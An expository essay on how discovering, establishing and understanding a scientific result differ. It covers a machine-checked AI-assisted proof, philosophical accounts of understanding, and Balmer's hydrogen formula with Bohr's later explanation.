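# Discovery and understanding in science: results that come before their explanation

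## Discovering a result, establishing it and understanding it

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. He had found it with Claude, the AI model of his employer, Anthropic. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. A day later the communities around the checking software certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog, and looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

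Scientists have often known that something is right before anyone could say why. A result here means any statement, formula, method or prediction that science can use, such as a theorem, a cure or a law of nature. Researchers establish a result when they show that it is right, by a trial, a measurement, a test on new data or a proof. An explanation is an account of why the result holds that lets a person work out what would change if the conditions changed. Some established results still have no explanation. These are called unexplained results, and "unclaimed territory" is a loose name for all of them together.

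Finding a result is also different from establishing or understanding it. In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer ran calculations on an early Cambridge computer, saw a pattern in the solutions of equations called elliptic curves, and stated it as a conjecture without proof. The physicist Iulia Georgescu retells the episode in *Science Needs Scientists*, where she insists that "to discover is not to understand". Jocelyn Bell Burnell's discovery of the first pulsar is an example from outside mathematics. In late 1967 she was a second-year doctoral student watching the chart recorder of a new radio telescope when she noticed bursts that recurred at a fixed interval from one patch of sky. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, stress how little she understood them at the time: she took them for "scruff", kept collecting data, and learned only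 afterwards that she had found a new kind of astrophysical object.

Georgescu also calls discovery a prerequisite of understanding, arguing that nobody can understand a phenomenon that nobody has observed. That seems a little too strong, since physicists could explain why gravitational waves should exist about a century before detecting one. Still, discovery usually comes before understanding.

### One small theorem

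Adding up the odd numbers in order gives 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, then 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. These totals are 1², 2², 3² and 4², and anyone who notices this will guess that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². That guess is the discovery, and it took some arithmetic and the ability to recognize squares.

Nothing so far establishes the result. A fifth case agrees (25), and a computer could confirm a million more, but a pattern in numbers can hold for many cases and then fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

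To cover every n at once, mathematicians use proof by induction. Despite the name, this is strict deduction and has nothing to do with generalising from a run of cases. It needs two steps:

- The claim holds for n = 1, because 1 = 1².
- Suppose it holds for some n, so that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1. Adding it gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)². So the claim holds for n + 1 as well.

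The result holds for 1, so it holds for 2, then for 3, and so on, which proves it for every positive whole number. Yet a reader can check both steps and still feel slightly dissatisfied, because it remains strange that squares appear at all, even though the algebra is correct.

Now fill a grid with numbers, starting from the top left corner:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The grid has one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Each number after 1 forms an L-shaped layer around two sides of the square inside it. Wrapping a square of side n takes n cells along one side, n along the other and one for the corner, which makes 2n + 1, the next odd number. Adding the odd numbers in order therefore turns each square into the next, so their sum is always a square. The drawing has only four layers, but the same count works for a square of any size, so the argument covers every n.

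The examples suggest the claim but don't show that it is true in general, or why. The induction shows that it is true. The picture, together with the count of a general layer, also shows that it is true and gives a reason why.

Someone who has grasped the reason for the theorem can also use that reason in cases the theorem doesn't cover. For example, 7 + 9 + 11 is a 6 × 6 square with a 3 × 3 square missing from its corner, so the sum is 36 − 9 = 27. The same reasoning works for cubes. A layer round three faces of a cube of side n has three slabs of n² cells, three edges of n cells and one corner cell. The first three layers therefore have 7, 19 and 37 cells, and adding them to the single starting cell gives 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 4³ = 64. As a working definition, understanding is a person's grasp of an explanation, shown by using it in new cases like these, though philosophers dispute the exact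 definition.

### Whether a proof by induction explains

A sceptic could object that the picture and the algebra are the same thing, since anyone who reads the 2n + 1 in the induction as n + n + 1 will see the L-shaped layer. Philosophers have disagreed about whether induction explains such formulas. James Robert Brown thought the induction probably more explanatory than the diagram, because the step from n to n + 1 best characterises the natural numbers. Gila Hanna accepted the proof by induction of the similar formula for 1 + 2 + … + n, but denied that it shows why the formula holds.

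The philosopher Marc Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, quotes both and calls such exchanges of intuitions fruitless. His own argument assumes only that a proof can sometimes be an explanation and that explanations cannot be circular. If one fact helps to explain another, the second cannot help to explain the first.

For the odd numbers, the induction can begin at 5 instead of 1, since 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 = 5². From there it goes up as before. It also goes down, because subtracting the nth odd number, 2n − 1, from n² leaves (n − 1)². Together these steps prove the theorem. Suppose the ordinary proof, which starts at 1, explains the theorem. Then the case n = 1 is part of the reason why the theorem holds for every n, including n = 5. But the proof from 5 differs only in where it starts, so it must explain the theorem too, which makes the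 case n = 5 part of the reason for the case n = 1. Because this is circular, Lange concludes that neither proof explains the theorem.

Lange rejects the possible objection that the ordinary proof explains only the general statement and not the particular case of 5. He argues by analogy that Coulomb's law of electric force explains the field around every long, evenly charged wire, and so explains the field around any particular one.

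The weak point in Lange's argument is the claim that the two proofs differ only in where they start. Baker (2010), in *Mathematical induction and explanation*, points out that the proof from 5 also has a downward step. An inductive proof can manage with a single base case and a single kind of step only if it starts at 1 and goes up by ones. Anything more is unnecessary, and unnecessary parts are a known fault in explanations. For example, a spell cast on water does not help explain why salt dissolves in it. So the ordinary proof might explain the result while the proof from 5 does not. Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, agrees with Lange that the two proofs do not differ in any important way, but treats them as one explanation presented in two ways, so there is no circularity.

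Baker's reply seems enough to show that Lange's argument isn't decisive. It doesn't show that proofs by induction are explanatory, since a proof can need every one of its parts and still not help its reader understand why the result is true. Baker himself allows that Lange's conclusion may be correct and disputes only the argument for it.

Some evidence suggests that mathematicians who call a proof explanatory are expressing more than personal taste. D'Alessandro's survey of the field, *Explanation in Mathematics*, starts from the fact that mathematicians distinguish proofs that explain a result from proofs that only establish it. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, tested this by asking 38 mathematicians to judge how well several proofs of one proposition explain it. The mathematicians agreed to a very high degree,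 though some of their judgements contradicted what philosophers had written. The study covered only one proposition, but taste alone would be unlikely to produce that much agreement.

The logician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example where the contrast is starker than with the odd numbers. If two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4². School algebra proves this in a few lines, by multiplying out both sides of (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Avigad says that this proof "leaves the result mysterious".

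His second proof uses the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Each has a "norm", a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Sums of two squares are exactly the norms of these numbers, so the product of two such sums is also a sum of two squares. The proof also explains the two ways of writing 65. Multiplying (2 + i)(3 + 2i) gives 4 + 7i, so 65 = 4² + 7², and changing the sign in the second factor gives 8 − i, so 65 = 8² + 1².

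### Discovery, justification and explanation

Philosophers of science have long distinguished finding an idea from defending it. In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach named these the context of discovery and the context of justification, and Karl Popper drew much the same distinction. For them, how a scientist arrives at an idea was a matter of psychology, while whether the evidence supports it was a matter of logic, and only the second question belonged to philosophy. The standard illustration is August Kekulé, who is supposed to have found the ring structure of benzene by dreaming of atoms that formed chains. The story may well be apocryphal, as Duede and Friedman say of such tales, but even if it is true, the justification for the ring structure is how benzene behaves in the laboratory.

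This division is useful because it lets a guess come from anywhere, including a dream or a machine, and still count as knowledge once it has passed its tests. But it does not treat explanation separately. The induction fully justifies the claim about odd numbers, yet a reader can accept it and still wonder why the sums are squares. A result can therefore remain unexplained long after it has been justified.

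### Mechanisms, tested ranges and machines

A proof establishes a theorem for every case the theorem mentions, but a result about the physical world has been checked only under certain conditions, called its tested range. For example, a harbour master who has logged the times of high water for twenty years might predict tomorrow's tide accurately from the log without knowing what causes tides. The log's tested range is this harbour at its present depth and shape. If engineers dredge the channel, nobody can tell from the log alone whether the old times still hold. Someone who knows the mechanism, meaning the parts and processes that produce an effect, has a basis for judging. Here the mechanism is the pull of the Moon and Sun on the sea and the way the coast and seabed slow and funnel the water. Many explanations in the natural sciences describe mechanisms.

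Machine-learning models resemble the log on an enormous scale. Such a model is a program, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit a set of examples. No programmer writes the rules it ends up with. Many are opaque models, meaning that people can test their outputs but cannot follow their inner steps. Physics World reported in July 2026 that even the creators of some AI systems used in research struggle to explain how the systems reach their conclusions. As Duede and Friedman discuss, people therefore often can't tell whether an output depends on a feature that matters or on some accident of the data.

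An opaque tool and an unexplained result are different problems, though, and one can occur without the other. In 1953 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou simulated a chain of masses joined by slightly irregular springs on a computer at Los Alamos. They expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain and stay spread. Instead, as Georgescu recounts, it spread out and then came back. They knew every rule in the program because they had put it there, but they had no explanation for the result. The surprise helped to start decades of work on nonlinear systems.

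A formal proof is written out in full in a computer language so that a program can check every step. The software that does the checking, and usually helps with the writing, is called a proof assistant; the one used for the Riemann proof is Lean. A proof assistant's kernel, a comparatively small program, accepts or rejects each step, so trust in the theorem depends on the kernel and the wording of the statement, and hardly at all on who wrote the proof. Anyone can open any line and see which rule justifies it, but with 17 million lines, a person lacks a view of the whole.

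Henri Poincaré described this lack more than a century ago. He asked whether understanding a proof consists in examining each of its steps and finding it correct, and answered that almost everyone also wants to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. Avigad, who quotes him, adds that mathematicians ordinarily trust a proof because they understand how it works, rather than because they have checked it formally. This understanding gives them confidence in a long argument even though it could hide a slip anywhere. For most of the history of mathematics, then, establishing a hard theorem and understanding its proof were in practice largely the same work. A proof assistant makes it possible to establish a theorem without understanding its proof.

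## What philosophers mean by scientific understanding

The people who certified the Riemann proof know that the hypothesis is true, but that does not mean they understand why. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science paid little attention to this difference. Carl Hempel, whose work on explanation shaped the field, thought understanding was a subjective by-product of explanations and of no interest to philosophy. Many philosophers now disagree and have developed several rival accounts of what understanding is.

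*No Understanding without Explanation* (Strevens 2013) distinguishes several kinds of understanding. Understanding that the cat is on the mat takes only an awareness of the cat, the mat and their positions. Understanding why it is there also takes a grasp of the reason, perhaps that the cat likes the mat, or perhaps that somebody drugged it and left it there to recover. Understanding a theory means being able to explain things with it. In this sense, historians of chemistry understand phlogiston theory, the abandoned idea that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, although the chemists who believed it did not understand burning. Most of the dispute among philosophers is about understanding why something is the case.

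It helps to try every account on the same imaginary case. A farmer has a box with a keyboard and a printer. She can type in any factual question about the weather, and the box prints the correct answer. She can ask about tomorrow, or the year 1400, or whether there would be a frost if the wind dropped. The box never prints a reason, and she cannot open it. One autumn evening she learns from it that fog will fill her valley by dawn.

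A forecaster might reach the same conclusion in a different way. On a clear night the ground loses heat to the sky and chills the air just above it. If that air is damp and nearly still, some of its moisture condenses into droplets. Cold air draining off the slopes makes fog more likely on the valley floor. Both of them know that fog is coming, but the forecaster seems to have something more.

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that is never wrong about how a particle physics experiment will turn out, what a chemical reaction will yield or what a protein does. They expect it would revolutionise science and technology but still leave scientists dissatisfied, because scientists also want "to be able to grasp how the predictions are generated", a phrase from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks.

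### Seeing what follows without calculating

*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) proposes an account meant to fit how scientists actually work, including past scientists with very different ideas of what makes sense. De Regt developed it into a book in 2017. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and does not contradict itself. Intelligibility is the value that scientists attach to whichever qualities of a theory make it easier for them to use.

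That is rather vague, so de Regt adds a test. A theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences, in qualitative terms, without exact calculation. The theory that a gas consists of moving molecules easily meets this test. Heating a sealed container makes the molecules speed up, so they strike the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Anyone who pictures this can tell that the pressure will rise without using an equation, and needs one only to work out by how much. Likewise, if the forecaster hears that cloud is on its way, he sees at once that the ground will lose less heat and that the fog may not form.

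According to de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, a theory has to be easy to use because theories do not produce explanations by themselves. Scientists have to build a model that connects the theory with the phenomenon, and neither the theory nor the data determines what the model should leave out or approximate. Scientists have to judge this themselves, and they can only do so well if they have a feel for how the theory behaves.

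One of their examples comes from astrophysics. When a massive black hole tears a star apart, the signal sometimes contains visible and ultraviolet light, and astronomers wanted to know why. A simulation predicted that a bubble of gas forms around the torn star, and that its surface is the right temperature to emit this light. The match makes the model plausible. But astronomers understand the signal only when they can trace how the model's physics produces the bubble, which may not be obvious in a complicated simulation. A simulation that nobody could follow would be somewhat like a weather box.

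Intelligibility depends on the scientists as well as on the theory. Lord Kelvin's test for understanding a subject in physics was "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" Quantum theory failed that test, and physicists learned to work with other tools. De Regt therefore treats mechanical models and pictures as aids that suit some people and periods. He argues that this does not make intelligibility only a matter of taste, because anyone can check whether a given group can see what follows from a theory.

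A review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contains a harder objection. The reviewer points out that just-so stories, invented after the event to fit the facts, seem able to meet all of de Regt's conditions. Suppose the farmer believes that the river gives off mist on nights when it is resting, and counts every foggy night as a resting night. Her story is consistent and no observation could contradict it. De Regt can answer that nobody can work out anything new from it, and he rejects intelligent design for a similar reason, that its principles do not yield specific explanations. But he also allows that psychology and sociology rely on loosely defined principles, and the reviewer doubts that these do any better. The account seems to need a stricter condition than agreement with observation, and de Regt is reluctant to add one.

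The farmer with the box does not understand the fog on this account, since she has no theory on which an explanation could rest. The box is extremely easy to use, but that does not amount to intelligibility, because using a theory, for de Regt, means building explanations with it. De Regt (2015) puts the view differently in *Scientific understanding*, where he identifies understanding with the ability to use a theory to generate predictions of how something will behave. The farmer comes closer to understanding on this version, since she can get any prediction she likes, but she cannot generate one herself and has to type every new question into the box.

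### Grasping a correct explanation

Strevens holds what he calls the simple view, that a person understands why something happens if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. An explanation is a set of statements with a certain structure, such as an argument that starts from laws of nature or a description of a causal process. To grasp it, a person has to grasp that the statements are true and how they fit together.

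Strevens holds that understanding requires a correct explanation because of cases like the young-earth creationists, who believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow every step of their story and feel that they understand the canyon, but they do not, because the story is false. He also requires a grasp of the explanation, not just knowledge of it. Suppose someone knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from them. (Strevens assumes for simplicity that Newton was right.) This person knows all the parts of a correct explanation, and knows that they fit together, but does not see how. Strevens thinks, plausibly, that this person does not understand Kepler's laws.

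The weak point of this account is that it relies heavily on the word "grasp", which Strevens left unanalysed in 2013, calling the underlying relation between mind and world perhaps the deepest question in philosophy. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), he argues that a person grasps a property roughly to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. This makes grasping much less mysterious, but it also means that understanding depends on an ability after all.

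The simple view implies that nobody can understand what has no explanation. As far as anyone knows, no deeper laws explain general relativity (setting aside its difficult relationship with quantum mechanics), yet people say that physicists understand it. Strevens replies that physicists understand the theory because they can explain other things with it. But no one understands why mass interacts with space-time in just the way the theory describes, and perhaps no one ever will. So a result could stay unexplained forever because no explanation exists.

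In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), Khalifa defends a close relative of this view but thinks that "grasping" an explanation adds nothing to knowing it. On his account, to understand why something happens is to know an explanation of it, and understanding comes in degrees. A person has minimal understanding if they believe an approximately true explanation. Their understanding improves as they learn more of the correct explanations and how these are related, or as their beliefs about them come closer to scientific knowledge. Scientists gain such knowledge by comparing and testing rival explanations.

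Khalifa's main case comes from particle physics. In the late 1960s James Bjorken found that, when electrons scatter off protons at high energies, the results should depend on a single ratio of two quantities instead of on each quantity separately. Physicists called this "scaling". Emmanuel Paschos complained that "nobody seems to understand what this scaling means". Richard Feynman then proposed that a proton contains small particles and that a fast electron in effect hits just one of them. He called the particles partons, and physicists later identified them with quarks. In Khalifa's view, Bjorken's account fell short of understanding because it lacked the underlying physics and the evidence for it was still thin. He holds that physicists gained understanding when Feynman supplied the physics and they found that Feynman's model did better than its competitors.

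In a review that shares the book's title, de Regt and Höhl object that this does little justice to what Paschos wanted. Feynman's picture let physicists reason about scattering in qualitative, visual terms, which Khalifa treats as only a means to ordinary hypothesis testing. De Regt and Höhl also dispute his claim that anyone who believes an explanation can say what would happen if things were different. A student may believe her professor's explanation of an electric circuit and still have no idea what would happen if someone replaced one of its lights with a resistor. The example is convincing, and it suggests that Khalifa's minimal understanding is too weak to count as understanding, though he could answer that he meant it to be minimal.

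On both views the farmer lacks understanding because she has no explanation to grasp or to know. She does have an excellent source of evidence. She could ask about thousands of nights that differ only in cloud cover, then about thousands that differ only in wind, and so rule out rival explanations of fog faster than a meteorologist could. This would closely resemble Khalifa's scientific comparison of explanations, but she would have to do it herself.

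### Why it is not enough to hear the reason

Now suppose the manufacturer improves the box so that when the farmer types "Why?", it prints one true sentence: "There will be fog because the sky will be clear and the air damp and still." She rightly believes it.

A person can gain knowledge just by being told something, which philosophers call learning by testimony. Most of what anyone knows comes this way, including one's own date of birth and the distance to the Moon. The listener has to follow the words and have good reason to trust the source, but she can rely on the source's evidence without repeating the work. Understanding seems different, because it consists in seeing for oneself how one thing depends on another, and nobody can do that for someone else. In Duncan Pritchard's much-discussed example, a homeowner learns that faulty wiring started a house fire and tells a young child. The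 child then knows the cause but does not understand why the house burned down, having no idea how wiring could start a fire.

The philosopher Alison Hills builds her account around this gap. She holds that understanding why something is so takes a set of abilities, which together amount to a kind of intellectual control over the reason and what follows from it. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation and put it in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason for the conclusion, and they can do both in a case that is similar but not the same.

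The farmer can pass some of this test by repeating the sentence from the box. She can recite the reason and, if she hears that a night will be clear, damp and still, she can predict fog. But a similar case shows that she lacks understanding. Suppose a neighbour tells her that a January night will be clear, damp, still and well below freezing. The forecaster will expect frost on the fields, because the ground loses heat in the same way. The farmer has never heard about the ground losing heat, so she has nothing to reason from.

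Critics have raised two objections about these abilities. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, agrees that understanding involves abilities such as constructing explanations and drawing conclusions, but argues that ordinary knowledge of facts requires the same cognitive abilities. If so, understanding is not a special kind of know-how. Strevens objects to the strongest version of the requirement, that a person must be able to construct the explanation from its parts. Many people understand the tides but lack the imagination or mathematics to construct an explanation of them from gravitational physics. He regards the ability to do so as strong evidence of understanding, but not a precondition. His objection applies less to Hills's list, because most of it concerns using an explanation one already has. Still, a person who is tired, or slow with words, might fail several of her tests without having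 lost their understanding.

Khalifa also differs from the others about the improved box. On his account, the farmer now has minimal understanding because she believes a true explanation. She lacks scientific understanding because she has not compared that explanation with any alternatives. De Regt and Höhl count it as an advantage of his account that an expert's word alone does not give scientific understanding. Hills and Strevens would say that she does not yet understand the fog, or barely does.

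The simplest reply to the claim that testimony cannot pass on understanding is that it often can, when the listener has the right background. A meteorologist who has been wondering about the valley would understand at once on hearing the same sentence, because he already knows how clear skies, damp air and fog are connected. Teachers depend on this, and *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes explaining as above all a way of transmitting understanding from one person to another. A good explanation gives the listener the missing connections as well as the conclusion.

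Another reply is that testimony does not pass on knowledge so easily either. If the child has no notion of what wiring is, perhaps she does not know why the house burned down, only that a certain sentence is true. Strevens disagrees, because he thinks that someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still know facts about elms, and that someone for whom "H₂O" is a mere symbol can still know that water consists of it. Philosophers dispute how much a listener must bring to testimony to gain knowledge from it. According to Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, whether understanding why reduces to knowledge also remains among the most debated issues in the area.

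These replies seem to show that the difference is one of degree rather than kind, but they don't remove it. A listener can often learn a fact from someone else with very little work, but they have to piece an explanation together in their own mind, however well someone presents it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes the same contrast, treating understanding as an achievement that requires the inquirer's own grasp.

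### Understanding without an explanation

Peter Lipton asked what people gain from explanations and whether they could get the same benefits in another way. The benefits he had in mind include knowing what causes something, seeing that it had to happen and seeing how it could have happened. If understanding means having these benefits, an explanation is only one way to get it.

One of Lipton's examples is the orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards against the stars, largely because the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun at different speeds. Someone who plays with an orrery may see why this happens without being able to put it into words. Lipton thinks an explanation must be something a person can state, at least to themselves, so this person understands why the planets appear to move backwards without having an explanation.

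He also uses Galileo's argument about falling bodies. Suppose heavier things fall faster, and a heavy object is tied to a light one. The light one should slow the heavy one down, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy object alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy object, so it should also fall faster. It cannot do both, so heavier things cannot fall faster. The argument seems to show why weight makes no difference to how fast things fall, although it contains none of the physics that explains this.

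Strevens answers each case separately. He says the person with the orrery does grasp an explanation but can't articulate it. Galileo's argument, he says, relies on the physical intuition that tying a rope between two things doesn't affect how they fall. If this intuition is part of the correct explanation, the listener has implicitly grasped some of that explanation; if it isn't, the listener only feels enlightened. Khalifa is less strict. He allows that such cases may give some understanding, but argues that for each of them a correct explanation exists that would give more.

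In Lipton's boxing example, Malloy, the much better fighter, has agreed to go down in the tenth round, but Wilson floors him in the fifth with a lucky punch. Lipton thinks that a spectator who knows only about the agreement understands why Wilson won, because Wilson was going to win anyway. Strevens thinks that the spectator has the wrong explanation and so does not understand, which seems right. The agreement made a win for Wilson predictable, and that is worth knowing, but it played no part in the win that took place.

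The orrery is the more useful comparison for the weather box. Suppose the farmer with the original box, which never gives reasons, spends a few winters asking it hypothetical questions. She finds that adding cloud or wind removes the fog from the forecast, and eventually she can predict what the box will print, even for valleys she has never visited. Lipton could say that she has come to understand fog without an explanation, while Strevens could say that she has an explanation she can't yet put into words. They would agree about what she can do and how she differs from an owner who only ever asks about tomorrow. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether an unspoken explanation is still an explanation.

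### Understanding through what is false

Catherine Elgin questions a different requirement, that the things a person grasps must be true. For her, understanding a subject means grasping a connected body of information that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and lets a person draw conclusions about the subject. Not all of it has to be true. To explain why halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure, physicists treat the molecules as points that exert no forces on one another at a distance. Real molecules have size and attract each other. Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks they are part of what makes the model useful, because leaving out real features of the gas makes the important one easy to see.

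Her critics object that if false statements are allowed, something else has to rule out creationism. Strevens thinks we can keep the requirement of correctness, because a good idealisation, read properly, makes a true claim, while the creationists' account of the flood does not. Setting the forces between molecules to zero amounts to the true claim that those forces make no difference to whether the gas law approximately holds. Economists who assume perfectly rational people are likewise claiming that human irrationality makes no difference to the effect they want to explain, which he says is often far from obvious.

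This answer works well where scientists know which simplification they have made and why it is harmless, but less clearly where the false part is central to a theory. Newton treated gravity as a force, which general relativity does not, and it would be strange to say that nobody before Einstein understood anything about the orbits of the planets. Khalifa suggests that past scientists with false theories were on the right track without having full scientific understanding. De Regt and Höhl, who side with Elgin, reply that scientists have discarded most past theories as false and may well discard today's, so requiring truth could mean that nobody has any scientific understanding even now. De Regt also gives up the link between understanding and truth in his 2015 paper.

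The box makes Elgin's point clearer. Everything it prints is true, while a schoolchild's diagram of valley fog, drawn as a slab of motionless air on smooth ground, is false in nearly every detail. Yet a child who can use the diagram to work out what a breeze would do understands more about fog than the farmer with a drawer full of printouts.

### What the accounts agree on

Under every account on this list, the original farmer needs more than right answers to have any understanding of the fog. The accounts differ over what she lacks. For de Regt it is an intelligible theory, for Strevens and Khalifa a correct explanation, and for Hills command of the reasons. Lipton would want her to have at least some sense of the causes, and Elgin a connected body of information rather than separate truths. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) draws the corresponding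 distinction for working scientists, listing prediction, explanation, manipulation and understanding as related goods that don't always occur together.

They also agree that what she lacks has to do with how facts depend on one another. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate this with Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about the planets. Kepler's version is shorter because he found the relations that make one observation predictable from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar idea to Aristotle, who held that a person with real knowledge of a thing must also grasp its cause.

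Some philosophers think that only competence matters here. Queloz and Beckmann report that Robert Brandom identifies understanding with practical mastery and that Philipp Koralus recommends looking at competence directly. On such a view, the farmer may be missing little that matters as long as she has the box. Queloz and Beckmann reply that competence is hard to observe, since anyone choosing a doctor or a pilot sees only a small part of that person's record, mostly from routine conditions. People look for understanding because it is a quicker sign of who will cope when conditions change. This reply is weaker for a box stipulated to be perfect, but real instruments are not perfect, and it usually matters most whether they will keep working in new conditions.

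This is why new cases come up in every account. They are central to Hills's abilities and de Regt's test. Strevens treats the ability to construct an explanation as strong evidence of understanding, though he denies it is necessary, and Khalifa thinks that anyone with the concept of an explanation can answer some questions about what would happen if things were different. So most of these philosophers could accept, for practical purposes, the working definition of understanding as a person's grasp of an explanation, shown by using it in new cases. Lipton would want room for explanations that nobody has put into words, and Elgin for explanations that are not strictly true. All of them could also accept that understanding comes in degrees, so after a few winters of hypothetical questions the farmer may partly understand the fog, well before she could explain it to anyone else.

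## How a result is established without an explanation

The farmer in the story could rely on her weather box because it was perfect by assumption, but scientists have to establish a result before they rely on it. A machine-checked proof can do this for a theorem. In the natural sciences, researchers mostly do it by fitting a formula to measurements, running a comparative trial, or testing a model on data withheld from it. Each of these methods gives a guarantee, but only under conditions that are easy to forget.

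### Balmer's formula

Hydrogen gas glows when an electric current passes through it, and a prism splits the glow into a few sharp lines, each with its own wavelength, instead of a full rainbow. By the 1880s physicists had measured some of these wavelengths very precisely, but nobody knew why hydrogen gave out these and no others. Johann Balmer, who taught mathematics at a girls' school in Basel, found the pattern in the wavelengths. According to the history of mathematics archive MacTutor, he first published his discovery at 60.

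Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885), started from four lines that the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured. He looked for a single number that would turn all four wavelengths into simple fractions, and found 3645.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The four wavelengths are this number multiplied by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. The fractions look unrelated until one rewrites 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32. Then the top numbers are 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each bottom number is 4 less than the top one. So the rule is

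wavelength = 3645.6 × m² / (m² − 4)

| m | Formula (ångströms) | Ångström's measurement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 4860.8 | 4860.74 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 | −0.1 |

The largest gap is about one part in 40,000, but even a fit this close isn't strong evidence on its own, because many formulas can fit four numbers. For example, a cubic equation has four adjustable constants, which can be chosen to match Ångström's four measurements exactly, a closer fit than Balmer's. For m = 7, that cubic gives about 3245 ångströms and Balmer's formula gives 3969.65, so measuring the next line can distinguish between them.

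Balmer's formula predicted a fifth hydrogen line at 3969.65, but he knew of no such line. He assumed that either hydrogen did not emit it at ordinary temperatures or the formula did not hold in general. Then Professor Hagenbach told him that the photochemist Hermann Wilhelm Vogel and the astronomer William Huggins had already measured more hydrogen lines, some of them in the light of white stars. Vogel's figures for the next four lines were 3969, 3887, 3834 and 3795. The formula gives 3969.65, 3888.64, 3834.98 and 3797.5. The measured values are all slightly lower, and Balmer noted that a constant of 3645 would fit them better, but the pattern was clearly right. These lines are much better evidence for the formula than the first four because Balmer had not used them to build it.

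A fitted formula that passes such a test gives reliable values for the lines people have checked and reasonable predictions for nearby ones. Balmer calculated further lines, up to m = 17, but wrote that only observation could settle whether they fitted. He did not know whether other elements had similar formulas. He also pointed out that his rule had no visible connection with hydrogen's second, much more crowded spectrum.

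He also suspected that the 4 in the formula was really 2², and that replacing it with 3² or 4² would give other families of lines with the same constant in front. Nobody had seen such lines, so he supposed that they needed very different temperatures and pressures. He could not tell from his measurements whether the constant stayed the same.

### What Bohr added

The explanation came 28 years later. Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, began with Ernest Rutherford's picture of the atom as a tiny nucleus with electrons around it. By the physics of the time, an electron circling a nucleus should lose energy continuously and spiral inwards. Bohr assumed instead that:

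- the electron in a hydrogen atom can stay only in certain states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives out no light while it is in one of them;
- the energy needed to pull the electron out of state n is proportional to 1/n²;
- when the electron drops from state m to a lower state n, the atom gives out light whose frequency is the difference in energy divided by Planck's constant, h, a number that physicists had already met in the study of heat radiation.

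(He reached the second point by calculation, from a further assumption about how much energy the electron radiates as the nucleus captures it.) Together these give

frequency = K × (1/n² − 1/m²), where K = 2π² × (electron's mass) × (electron's charge)⁴ / h³

Wavelength is the speed of light, c, divided by frequency. For drops that end in state 2, the bracket is 1/4 − 1/m², which equals (m² − 4)/4m². The wavelength is therefore (4c/K) × m²/(m² − 4), which is Balmer's formula. Here m is the number of the state the electron starts from, 4 is the square of the number of the state it ends in, and the previously unexplained 3645.6 is 4c/K. Bohr calculated K from laboratory values for the electron and for h and got 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, while the hydrogen lines require 3.290 × 10¹⁵. He judged that the gap of about 6 per cent was within the errors of the laboratory values.

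Bohr's explanation also corrects Balmer's guess about other families of lines. In Bohr's formula the constant in front is n²c/K, so it changes with n. For the first line of the n = 3 family, Balmer's version gives about 8,330 ångströms and Bohr's gives about 18,750, in the infrared, where Friedrich Paschen had found the line in 1908. Balmer could not have seen this from the n = 2 lines, because n² is always 4 for them and was already part of his constant.

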